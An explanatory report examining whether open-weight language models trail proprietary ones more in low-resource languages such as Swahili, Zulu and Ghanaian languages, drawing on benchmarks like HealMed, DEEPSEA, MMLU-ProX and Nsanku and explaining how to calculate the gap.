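# The gap between proprietary and open-weight language models outside English, and what it means for access to AI in poorer countries

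## What is being compared, and how the gap is calculated

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Its makers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve its predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a model of this kind to reply to users.

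Most language models work better in English than in Swahili or Bengali. Some models run only on their owners' computers, while others are files that anyone can download. Much of the argument about AI in poorer countries depends on how these two differences combine, and confusing them easily leads to mistakes.

### Proprietary, open-weight and open-source models

People can use a proprietary model only through its owner's website, app or paid interface. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way. The company keeps the weights on servers it controls and decides what to charge, which countries to serve and when to retire an old version.

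An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Examples are Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. With suitable hardware, a hospital or university can run such a model offline or train it further on a language it handles badly. Many users instead pay a hosting company to run the model for them. Google makes both open-weight and proprietary models, so the distinction applies to models rather than companies.

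Strictly, "open-source" also requires the training data and code to be public. Olmo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, meets that test. BLOOM, which several hundred volunteers built in 2022 to write in 46 languages, comes close, though its licence restricts some uses. Many papers use the term loosely for any downloadable model. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, call Llama 3.1 open-source, although Meta has not released its training data. The distinction will hardly matter to someone in Nairobi who just wants to run a model, but it will matter a lot to someone who wants to know how much Swahili it was trained on, because outsiders cannot check that without the data.

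### Why ability differs by language

Language models learn from text, mostly from the web. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public collection of web text in over 1,000 languages, attributes a model's abilities largely to its training data and notes that the web supplies far more data in some languages than in others. It adds that developers of both commercial and open models often aim only at the languages with plenty of data. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes the result as a self-reinforcing cycle in which English had a long head start. More text makes for better models, which attract users and investment, which pay for further development.

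English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, from August 2026. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* lists English at 49.5% of websites that month, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%.

The imbalance is clearer when each language's share of text is compared with its share of speakers. Wilson and colleagues did this for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers draw their training text. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, Chinese has 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. English's share of pages is therefore more than twice its share of speakers, while Arabic's is about a sixth.

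How much text a language has online depends on its speakers' wealth as well as their number. The World Bank notes that languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that a European collection of web text contains about 10.0 billion words of Catalan, a language of roughly ten million people, and 8.6 billion words of Hindi.

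These shares are all approximate. Penedo and colleagues classed about 40% of Common Crawl's documents as English. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, a later release of the European collection, report 55%, but they counted tokens (the pieces of words that models read) rather than documents. They also removed repeated pages across the whole collection for nearly every language, but only within each crawl for English, so some of that 55% is probably duplicate text. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and its language detector recognises only 160 languages, as Vaughan (2025) explains in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*. "Nearly half" is a fair rough figure for English, but the percentages for the smallest languages are less reliable.

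The subject of the text also matters. In up to 25 of the language collections in HPLT 3.0, many of them for African languages, more than half of the documents come from Bible websites. A model can learn a good deal of grammar from scripture, but not much about crop disease or bank loans. Text can also be labelled with the wrong language. Fluent readers who checked a sample of the Bosnian collection found that between two thirds and three quarters of it was in another language, mostly Serbian.

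### "Low-resource" does not mean "few speakers"

Researchers sort languages by how much material exists for building language technology. The classification they cite most, from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), has six classes based on the amount of labelled and unlabelled data in each language. Labelled data is text or speech that people have annotated for a purpose, such as sentences marked as praise or complaint. The paper measures it by the number of entries in two large catalogues of datasets, and measures unlabelled data, or plain text, by the number of Wikipedia pages. The table takes its count for class 3 from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which restates the scheme.

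| Class | Name | Typical position | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost no data of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Fijian |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
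| 4 | Underdogs | Much plain text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both, with heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Later papers often group the six classes into three. *Aya Dataset* (2024), which describes a multilingual training collection, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource.

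The scheme is becoming outdated. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues with good reason that the amount of text in web crawls is a better guide than Wikipedia pages. The scheme puts Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, in class 3 and Swahili in class 2, one class lower, even though the 2025 European collection has about 86 million words of Cebuano and about 718 million of Swahili.

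Swahili is also the standard example of a big language with few resources. *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts Swahili at 200 million speakers and contrasts it with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but has been extensively documented and digitally preserved. Other estimates put Swahili nearer 100 million speakers, most of whom speak it as a second language. The official annual survey found 844,300 Welsh speakers in Wales in 2025, according to the Pembrokeshire Herald's *Number of Welsh speakers falls for second year running*. The Welsh news site Nation.Cymru reports that the 2021 census found 538,300.

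The contrast is real, but Swahili has more web text in total. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset* counts 718 million words of Swahili and 409 million of Welsh. Welsh has far more per speaker, with roughly 500 words for each speaker in the survey, against between four and seven for Swahili. But a model learns from the total, not the amount per speaker, and both totals are tiny next to the 2.86 trillion words of English in the same collection, which is about 4,000 times as much as Swahili and 7,000 times as much as Welsh. *Aya Model* (2024) accordingly lists both languages as low-resource.

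Welsh does have more usable material than Swahili. The collection began with 10.1 million matched Swahili-English sentence pairs and 9.4 million Welsh-English ones. Removing bad matches and duplicates left 2.0 million Swahili pairs and 3.9 million Welsh ones. Penedo and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary Swahili web pages. Their test models did best when the researchers discarded almost 65% of the pages that the language detector had labelled as Swahili.

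### The three gaps

Suppose a proprietary model and an open-weight model take the same test in English and in Swahili. In this invented example, the proprietary model scores 90% in English and 84% in Swahili, and the open-weight model scores 86% and 64%.

The *language gap* is a model's score in English minus its score in the other language. Here it is 6 percentage points for the proprietary model (90 − 84) and 22 for the open-weight one (86 − 64).

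The *open–proprietary gap* is the proprietary model's score minus the open-weight model's score in the same language. It is 4 points in English (90 − 86) and 20 in Swahili (84 − 64).

The *widening outside English* is the open–proprietary gap in the other language minus the open–proprietary gap in English: 20 − 4 = 16 points. Subtracting the two language gaps gives the same number, 22 − 6 = 16, and it always will, because both sums use the same four scores:

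(P_sw − O_sw) − (P_en − O_en) = (O_en − O_sw) − (P_en − P_sw)

P and O stand for the proprietary and the open-weight model, and the small letters stand for the language. A study must report all four scores for readers to calculate the widening. A study that tests only open-weight models can show that they are bad at Swahili, but not that proprietary models are better.

The language gap can be large without any widening. If both models scored 90% in English and 60% in Swahili, Swahili speakers would get a much worse product, and paying for the proprietary model would not help them. The remedy would be to improve both kinds of model in Swahili, whereas a widening of 16 points is a problem of who has access to which model.

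Gaps measured in percentage points can also mislead when scores are close to 100%. Suppose the proprietary model scores 98% in English and 80% in Swahili, and the open-weight model scores 96% and 70%. The gap grows from 2 points in English to 10 in Swahili. But the open-weight model makes twice as many mistakes as the proprietary one in English (4 against 2 per hundred questions) and only one and a half times as many in Swahili (30 against 20), so the gap is smaller in Swahili when measured by the ratio of errors. Points are the usual measure, but if the English test is easy, both models score near 100% and the English gap in points has to be small.

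### Which open-weight model?

The term "open-weight model" covers models that need very different hardware. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. At the common two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 810 gigabytes, so it needs a server with several expensive AI chips. Some later open-weight models are even larger. The smallest version has 8 billion parameters and needs about 16 gigabytes, or about 4 with heavy compression, so it fits on a single chip or a decent laptop.

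Add a small open-weight model to the invented example, scoring 70% in English and 35% in Swahili:

| Model | English | Swahili | Language gap | Gap to proprietary, English | Gap to proprietary, Swahili | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 90 | 84 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Large open-weight | 86 | 64 | 22 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Small open-weight | 70 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 49 | 29 |

Changing only the open-weight model nearly doubles how much the gap widens. Either choice is reasonable, because the large model shows the best that open weights can do, while the small one shows what a clinic with one laptop can run itself.

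Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, against 77% for high-income countries, according to Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a World Bank atlas. They recommend "Small AI", meaning light applications that run on ordinary phones. But they also point out that countries can buy computing power from abroad, so someone who could never afford the machine may still be able to run a large open-weight model on a rented server. That depends on the price, which test scores don't measure.

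### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25%, so the small model's 35% in Swahili would be a very poor result.

Translation has no single right answer, so it needs other measures. BLEU scores a translation by how many of its words and short runs of words also appear in a human translation of the same text, and penalizes output that is too short. chrF compares short runs of characters instead, so it gives partial credit for a word with the right stem but the wrong ending. This helps with a language like Swahili, which packs a lot of grammar into single words.

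Accuracy and BLEU both usually run from 0 to 100, but a point of BLEU is not equivalent to a percentage point of accuracy, so averaging them makes no sense. Translation tests also have no English-only version to use as a baseline. They can therefore measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in Swahili, but not how much wider it is than the gap in English.

### The exclusion argument

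Stanford HAI describes the weakness of language models outside English as "systematic exclusion", referring to models in general. Its *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) adds that most major models are also not accessible in parts of the Global South. A narrower argument is that many people in poorer countries have to rely on open-weight models because they cannot afford or cannot get the best proprietary ones. Open-weight models are much worse in the languages these people speak, so on this argument the gap shuts them out of much of the benefit of AI.

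## Results from tests translated into many languages

The exclusion argument depends on open-weight models being much worse than proprietary ones in the languages of poorer countries. The most direct check is to translate one set of questions into several languages and give every version to every model. If the translations are good, a question about kidney failure is as hard in Zulu as in German, so a model that gets it right in German and wrong in Zulu has a problem with Zulu. English is nearly always one of the versions, so these tests usually supply all four scores needed to calculate how much the gap widens outside English.

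Translated tests are limited because their questions reflect the concerns of whoever wrote the originals. A Swahili version of an American medical licensing exam shows whether a model can follow medical Swahili, but a nurse in Tanzania would mostly ask about other things. Many of the tests are also multiple choice, and a model can pick the right answer without being able to write a decent sentence in the language.

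On ALM-Bench, an early test from 2024 with questions about images in 100 languages, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.8% and the best open-weight model scored about 52%. Those models are now obsolete, and an average over 100 languages cannot show how much of the 27-point gap also existed in English. Tests from 2026 are more informative.

### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Each set has 300 multiple-choice exam questions, 300 pairs of statements where the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, and 400 free-text questions. Software produced the first translations, then two bilingual medical experts checked and corrected every item. Their corrections changed the scores most in the three lower-resource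 languages.

The researchers tested fourteen models on the first two parts, five proprietary and nine open-weight. Three of the open-weight models specialise in medicine. Qwen3-32B counts twice among the nine because the researchers ran it with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before it answers.

The researchers compared each model's average in the first six languages with its average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. (This differs slightly from the language gap, because English is only one of the six.) The five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the three lower-resource languages, where they averaged 79.0% to 84.0%. None of the other models averaged more than 60.0% in those three languages.

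Thai, Swahili and Zulu turn out to be very different cases, though. This table averages the full results of *HealMed* over its six sets of exam questions and paired statements:

| Model | English | Thai | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash (proprietary) | 88.7 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4 (proprietary) | 84.2 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 81.8 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 30.3 |
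| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.4 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.0 | 70.4 | 45.3 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.3 | 49.8 |

Qwen3-32B is only 2.4 points behind GPT-5.4 in English, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 600 questions per language. The gap is similar in Thai, at 3.6 points, but widens to 17 points in Swahili and 48 in Zulu. GPT-5.4 is ten months newer and probably much larger, but those advantages hardly show in English.

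On average, the 14 models scored 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English. The drop was slightly larger in Japanese (6.1) and Chinese (6.5), even though the Joshi classification counts Thai as a lower-resource language. It was 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The scores of the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points in English and 44.4 in Zulu, so choosing the right model matters about five times as much to a Zulu speaker as to an English speaker.

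Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same average over all nine languages, 65.3% and 65.0%, but Qwen's score drops 26.8 points between the two groups of languages and Gemma's only 9.7. Someone choosing by English scores would pick Qwen, which is 6 points better in English but 16 points worse in Swahili and 24 points worse in Zulu. Size cannot explain Qwen's larger drop, since Gemma has little more than a third as many parameters. A difference in training data might, but neither Google nor Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has published its data.

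Some of the lowest scores are too low to be a measure of medical knowledge. On one set of 75 Spanish exam questions translated into Zulu, Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode got only one right, when random guessing would get at least 15 or so. A model that does worse than chance is probably failing to follow the instruction to reply with a single letter. That is still a failure to cope with Zulu, but the score is weak evidence of how much medical knowledge the model could use with a different prompt.

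Extra medical training does not reliably close the gap. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, scores 6 points higher than the ordinary Gemma in English, about the same in Swahili and 9 points lower in Zulu. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model built on Qwen2.5-72B, scores less than 4 points higher than Qwen in English but 18 points higher in Zulu, where Qwen's score was very low.

### Writing medical answers

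The 400 free-text questions are closer to how people use a chatbot. The researchers gave them to ten of the models and had another model, GPT-5.5, grade each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness and safety.

In English, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.31 on a five-point scale, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 4.10. In Zulu it scored 3.33, which was 0.9 points below GPT-5.4's 4.23. All eight open-weight models did worse in the lower-resource languages, with the largest drops for MediPhi, a small medical model (1.38), and Qwen2.5-72B (1.35). The scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, the two proprietary models in this comparison, did not drop.

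The grader separately checked the answers for language problems. Across the ten models, it found wrong or misleading medical terms in 50.0% of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones, and serious fluency problems in 39.6% and 52.7%, respectively. In 17.0% of the Swahili answers and 30.9% of the Zulu ones, the model replied in the wrong language or mixed languages confusingly. A patient who asks in Zulu and gets a reply partly in English may not be able to use it, even if the medical advice is correct.

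These grades are less trustworthy than the exam scores. GPT-5.4 did better in Zulu than in English, which is hard to believe and suggests that the grader, GPT-5.5, marks Zulu more leniently. The grader also comes from the same company as the winning model. Doctors checked its marks only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. They agreed with it closely in Thai but hardly at all in Japanese. Lenient marking in Zulu would help the open-weight models too, but they still scored lower in Zulu than in English.

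### Twelve languages of Southeast Asia

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for Southeast Asia, using professional translators for the languages that existing tests lacked. Of its 12 languages, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino are relatively well resourced. The other eight are Burmese, Cebuano, Ilocano, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay and Sundanese. The five tasks are school mathematics, school science, finding answers in a passage, summarizing an English article in the target language, and translating from English. For mathematics and science, the researchers told the models to reason in the language of the question.

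The test comes from Google Research, and Google also makes the best proprietary model tested, Gemini-3.7-Flash, and the best general-purpose open-weight one, Gemma-3-27B. In mathematics, Gemini scored 99.2% in English and 96.4% in the eight low-resource languages, while Gemma scored 96.0% and 83.6%. The gap between them was 3.2 points in English and 12.8 points in the low-resource languages.

The same sum works for every task except translation, which has no English version. All the gaps below are Gemini's score minus Gemma's:

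| Task | English | Four better-resourced languages | Eight low-resource languages | Widening, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (accuracy) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| Science (accuracy) | 7.3 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Finding answers (word overlap) | 2.4 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Summaries (chrF) | 4.3 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

The summaries are the weakest evidence here, because in four of the languages the articles being summarized differ from the English ones. The translation scores measure errors, so lower is better. Gemini scored 2.4 and Gemma 2.9 in the better-resourced languages, but the gap was much wider in the others (3.5 and 6.1).

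The mathematics gap did not widen when measured as a ratio of mistakes rather than a difference in scores. Gemma made five times as many mistakes as Gemini in English (4.0 per hundred questions against 0.8) and about four and a half times as many in the low-resource languages (16.4 against 3.6). On that view, the English test was too easy to separate the two models. But Gemini made only two mistakes on the 250 English questions, so one more would have changed the English ratio a lot. Science is a better guide because neither model scored near 100%. Gemma made about one and a half times as many science mistakes as Gemini in English and twice as many in the low-resource languages, so the gap widened by either measure.

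Small models did far worse. Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.2% on the mathematics questions in English, 78.3% in the four better-resourced languages and 36.2% in the eight low-resource ones. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.6% in English to 38.8% in the low-resource languages. Qwen trailed Gemini by 6 points in English and by 60 in the low-resource languages. Models of this size are the ones a school or clinic could run on its own laptop, but trying one in English would not show how much worse it does in Lao.

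Southeast Asia also has its own open-weight models, the SEA-LION family, which AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapts to the region's languages. SEA-LION-v4-27B scored 96.0% in mathematics in English, 92.7% in the better-resourced languages and 83.8% in the low-resource ones. In science it scored 78.1%, 76.2% and 71.5%. Han and colleagues call these results impressive, but they are almost the same as those of Gemma-3-27B, the model it was built from. The older and smaller SEA-LION-v3-9B improved more on its starting model, scoring 70.0% in low-resource mathematics compared with 61.2% for Gemma-2-9B. Regional training may add less now that the starting models are better.

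The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano, a language of the northern Philippines, but "body" in Cebuano, a more widely spoken Philippine language. Some models given an Ilocano arithmetic problem about weeks started to reason about health. On a task that required copying answers exactly from a passage, models often lost marks in Burmese and Khmer by writing Western digits where the passage used local ones. GPT-5.6-Luna, a strong proprietary model, scored only 73.8 on that task in English because it paraphrased when the instructions told it to copy. Scores on this task therefore partly measure how well models follow instructions.

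### Long documents from the United Nations

All these questions are short. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five proprietary and seven open-weight models on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, which exist in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The tasks include finding a fact, restoring a missing paragraph, summarizing a whole report and translating it.

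Li and colleagues conclude that large open-weight models match proprietary ones in higher-resource languages but trail them in lower-resource ones, and that small open-weight models trail by more. For example, on the task of finding a fact in a single paragraph, GPT-5 leads Gemma-3-27B, a small open-weight model, by 9.0 points in English, 13.1 in Arabic and 17.7 in Russian.

But "lower-resource" means something different here, because all six languages belong to the top two classes of the Joshi scheme. The study therefore provides no evidence about Hausa or Khmer. The results are also mixed across tasks. Two open-weight models, GLM-4.5 (26.9) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (26.2), produced the best summaries, as measured by overlap with the UN's own, while GPT-5 scored 15.5. In translation, GPT-5 reached a BLEU score of 35.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 28.5, while Gemma scored about 2, which is too low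 to count as translation. Li and colleagues do show that a smaller model can struggle with long documents even in well-supported languages such as Russian and Arabic.

### A large open-weight model that did better

So far the proprietary models have won nearly everywhere that resources are scarce. The main exception comes from a somewhat older test. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLU-ProX*, translated 11,829 difficult exam questions into 28 languages besides English and gave them to 36 models. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing gets only about 10%. These are some of the scores from May 2025:

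| Language | GPT-4.1 (proprietary) | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 66.5 |
| Hindi | 74.5 | 77.5 | 71.6 | 58.4 |
| Swahili | 71.9 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 52.8 |
| Zulu | 65.0 | 67.3 | 53.7 | 40.7 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 57.0 | 47.7 | 32.4 |
| Wolof | 43.2 | 58.6 | 47.3 | 8.8 |

The open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 tied with GPT-4.1 in English and beat it in every other language in the table. In Wolof, a language of Senegal, it was 15 points ahead. The open-weight model therefore did better relative to the proprietary one outside English, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the exclusion argument.

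The comparison is arguably unfair to GPT-4.1, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4.1 does not. DeepSeek-V3 is the fairer match, since it also answers without lengthy reasoning. It tied with GPT-4.1 in English but scored 8.5 points lower in Swahili and 11.3 lower in Zulu, though it was still ahead in Wolof. R1 also beat OpenAI's own reasoning model in the test, o4-mini, in all four African languages in the table, including Wolof, where o4-mini scored just 24.1%. But o4-mini is small by OpenAI's standards, so this comparison is not conclusive either. R1's results do at least show that open-weight models can perform well in African languages.

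The Wolof and Yoruba scores should be read with some caution. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated the questions, and other models checked its work. Professional translators reviewed samples in 15 of the languages and rated accuracy at 4.70 out of 5 in Chinese, but 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. Some of the wrong answers in those two languages must come from badly translated questions. But bad translations would lower every model's score, so they can hardly explain why R1 did so much better than GPT-4.1 on the same questions.

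R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it needs a server that few organisations in poor countries own. *HealMed* tested DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size, but not R1. The largest open-weight model in the Southeast Asian test has 27 billion parameters. These tests therefore provide a lot of evidence about small and medium-sized open-weight models and less about the best ones.

### Leaderboards that cover more languages

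A single study goes out of date within months, but a public leaderboard can add new models as they appear. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a leaderboard that Germany's development ministry and its partners built to cover up to 200 languages. It tests both proprietary and open-weight models on translation, topic classification, general knowledge, science, mathematics and truthfulness. Google's models led in July 2025.

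The monitor's coverage is impressive, but its scores for any one language are close to useless for comparing two models. Each automated run uses only ten items per model, task and language, so one lucky guess adds 10 points. Averages over many languages are much steadier. A low score in a language that no existing dataset covered may also reflect a garbled question, because Pomerenke and colleagues used Google Translate for those languages, and it tends to be worst in the languages where the models are worst.

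Google's models also top a smaller leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, which covers 16 languages including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with an average of 93.2%, followed by two other Gemini 3 models with 92.7% and 92.2%. A terrible score in any one language is unlikely, because the leader would need nearly perfect scores in the others to average 93.2%. But it could still be weak in a language such as Yoruba or Burmese. If it averaged 95% in the other 15 languages, it would have scored only about 66% in that one.

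### Where the gap widens

The studies use different questions and models, so their results shouldn't be averaged. But each test has an open-weight model that scores close to a proprietary one in English, and the pair can be compared in a language with plenty of text and in one with little. The numbers are in points, and a negative number means the open-weight model did better relative to the proprietary one than it did in English.

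| Test | Pair | Gap in English | Widening, better-resourced | Widening, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HealMed* | GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B, thinking | 2 | 1 (Spanish) | 46 (Zulu) |
| Han and colleagues, mathematics | Gemini-3.7-Flash and Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 2 (four languages) | 10 (eight languages) |
| Xuan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 1 (Spanish) | 11 (Zulu) |
| Xuan and colleagues | GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | −3 (Spanish) | −3 (Zulu) |

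The gap between open-weight and proprietary models is about the same in better-resourced languages, including Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai, as it is in English. The gap therefore varies across non-English languages and across poorer countries. Someone in Jakarta who has to use Gemma instead of Gemini loses little more than someone in London who does the same.

The gap widens in languages with very little text, by an amount that depends heavily on the open-weight model. For Zulu, it widens by 46 points with one model and narrows with another. So these tests support the exclusion argument, but only for some languages, and mostly for people limited to small or medium-sized models. A Zulu speaker who can use a very large open-weight model through a hosting company may be in a much better position than one who has only a laptop.

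## Results from African languages and from speech

Translated tests cover only a few of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, so they provide little evidence about the rest. Swahili and Zulu are among the African languages with the most text, so a model that handles them may still fail in Dagbani or Kikuyu.

These tests also use only written text. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) notes that many African languages are mostly spoken rather than written, and that their speakers often learn to read in a colonial language. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the world's smaller languages have little written material or standard spelling. A farmer who speaks Dagbani but cannot read cannot use a text-only chatbot, however good its written Dagbani is.

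### Translating the languages of Ghana

The widest test of a single African country comes from Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026), in *Nsanku*. They gave 19 models Bible verses to translate between English and 43 Ghanaian languages, and scored each model by the average of its BLEU and chrF scores. These are some of the results from January 2026:

| Model | BLEU | chrF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
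| Gemini-2.5-Flash (proprietary) | 24.60 | 29.16 | 26.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (proprietary) | 22.46 | 27.28 | 24.87 |
| GPT-4.1 (proprietary) | 21.15 | 25.24 | 23.20 |
| Kimi-K2 | 16.48 | 25.25 | 20.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.72 | 24.87 | 19.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.61 | 22.38 | 15.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.15 | 19.91 | 12.03 |

The three proprietary models took the top three places. Kimi-K2, the best open-weight model, scored 6 points below Gemini, even though it has about a trillion parameters and needs a very expensive server. The median score of the 19 models is 15.99, from Qwen3-235B. Moore and colleagues give the median as about 13.67, which is the score of the model in thirteenth place.

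The size of the gap depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 scored almost 5 points higher than Kimi-K2 on BLEU, which counts exact word matches, but they tied on chrF, which also counts matching parts of words. Kimi-K2 seems to get the stem right about as often as GPT-4.1, but the whole word less often. Readers may well understand a word with the wrong ending, so BLEU probably overstates how much worse the open-weight model is in practice.

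By a common rule of thumb, readers can usually follow the gist of a translation with a BLEU score in the twenties, despite serious errors, but struggle when the score is in the teens. On that basis, Gemini could convey the gist of a letter and Kimi-K2 often could not, but neither would be safe for translating medicine instructions.

A high average score also doesn't guarantee that a model does well in a given language. Moore and colleagues measured how much each model's scores varied between languages, and none of the 19 models combined a high average with steady scores. The five best models all varied widely. Some weaker models varied less, but a model's scores can be steady because it does badly in nearly every language.

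These numbers should be treated with caution because results on scripture may not carry over to everyday text. Some models were also probably trained on the same verses and could recall them instead of translating. Siwu, a language with few speakers, scored 25.73 on average across the models, while Twi, one of the country's most widely spoken languages, scored 21.82. Moore and colleagues suspect that the quality of the published Bible translations affects the results, and it is hard to find another explanation for Siwu coming first.

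The paper also gives the number of sentences per language as 200 in one section and 300 in another, and it does not make clear whether the models translated into English or out of it. The direction matters because writing a little-known language is usually much harder than reading it. The list of models includes two entries for Google's Gemma-2-9B with nearly identical names, which scored 14.33 and 12.23. If they are the same model, a difference of 2 points means very little, though the 6 points between Gemini and Kimi-K2 are harder to dismiss.

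### African tests with an English version

Unlike *Nsanku*, AfroBench has an English baseline. It combines existing tests in 64 African languages, and has a shorter version with seven tasks in 14 African languages and English. The tasks include classifying news topics, solving mathematics problems and translating.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for the short version. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages, while the open-weight Gemma-3-27B averaged 79.5 and 52.6. The gap between the two models was 1.5 points in English and 14.4 in the African languages.

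On English reading comprehension, GPT-4.1 scored only 73.9%, while the much smaller Gemma-2-9B scored 93.7%. This probably has more to do with the format of the answers than with reading ability. Without that task, the gap still widens by 11 points instead of 13.

By the same scores, open-weight models seem to have been catching up. Gemma-2-27B, from 2024, averaged 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages. Gemma-3-27B, released the following year at the same size, scored slightly lower in English but 9 points higher in the African languages.

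Azime and colleagues published their report in October 2026, but most of its scores are much older. Its comparison of world regions uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash, so it cannot show how the gap has changed since then. The report mainly aims to choose languages for future AI safety tests. It rates 15 languages "fully ready", including Hausa, Yoruba and Somali, partly because they have many speakers or are spoken in a country with a national AI policy. The rating means that researchers could reasonably include a language in a safety test, but models may still be poor at it.

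*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026), a more recent mathematics test, adds little on African languages because Amharic is the only one it includes. It tested 27 models in 18 languages that earlier mathematics tests had neglected. The models scored 4.86 points lower in Amharic than in high-resource languages, compared with an average drop of 2.15 points across all 18. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both proprietary, were among the models whose scores varied least across languages.

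However, the researchers limited each answer to 2,000 tokens, and models often reached the limit before they finished reasoning. A model that needed 3,000 tokens to solve a problem would get no credit for it in any language. The scores therefore partly measure how briefly a model reasons, which makes them weak evidence about the gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

### Questions about African life

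None of these tests shows whether a model knows much about the places where people speak the languages. For *Afri-MCQA*, native speakers in 12 countries wrote about 7,500 questions and answers about pictures of local food, clothing, landmarks and so on. They wrote each question in English and in one of 15 African languages, then recorded themselves reading it aloud, though two of the languages have no English recordings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the multiple-choice version, where guessing gets 25%:

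| Model | Text, English | Text, African languages | Audio, English | Audio, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (proprietary) | 78.7 | 76.3 | 81.6 | 73.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.8 | 43.6 | – | – |
| Gemma-3n-4B | 55.2 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 49.8 | 31.3 | 51.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 50.7 | 31.0 | 48.7 | 29.5 |

In text, Gemini lost 2.4 points when the question was in an African language, while Gemma-3-27B lost 15.2. The gap between them grew by 13 points, from 20 to 33, the same increase as on AfroBench. The agreement is reassuring, but both comparisons involve the same open-weight model.

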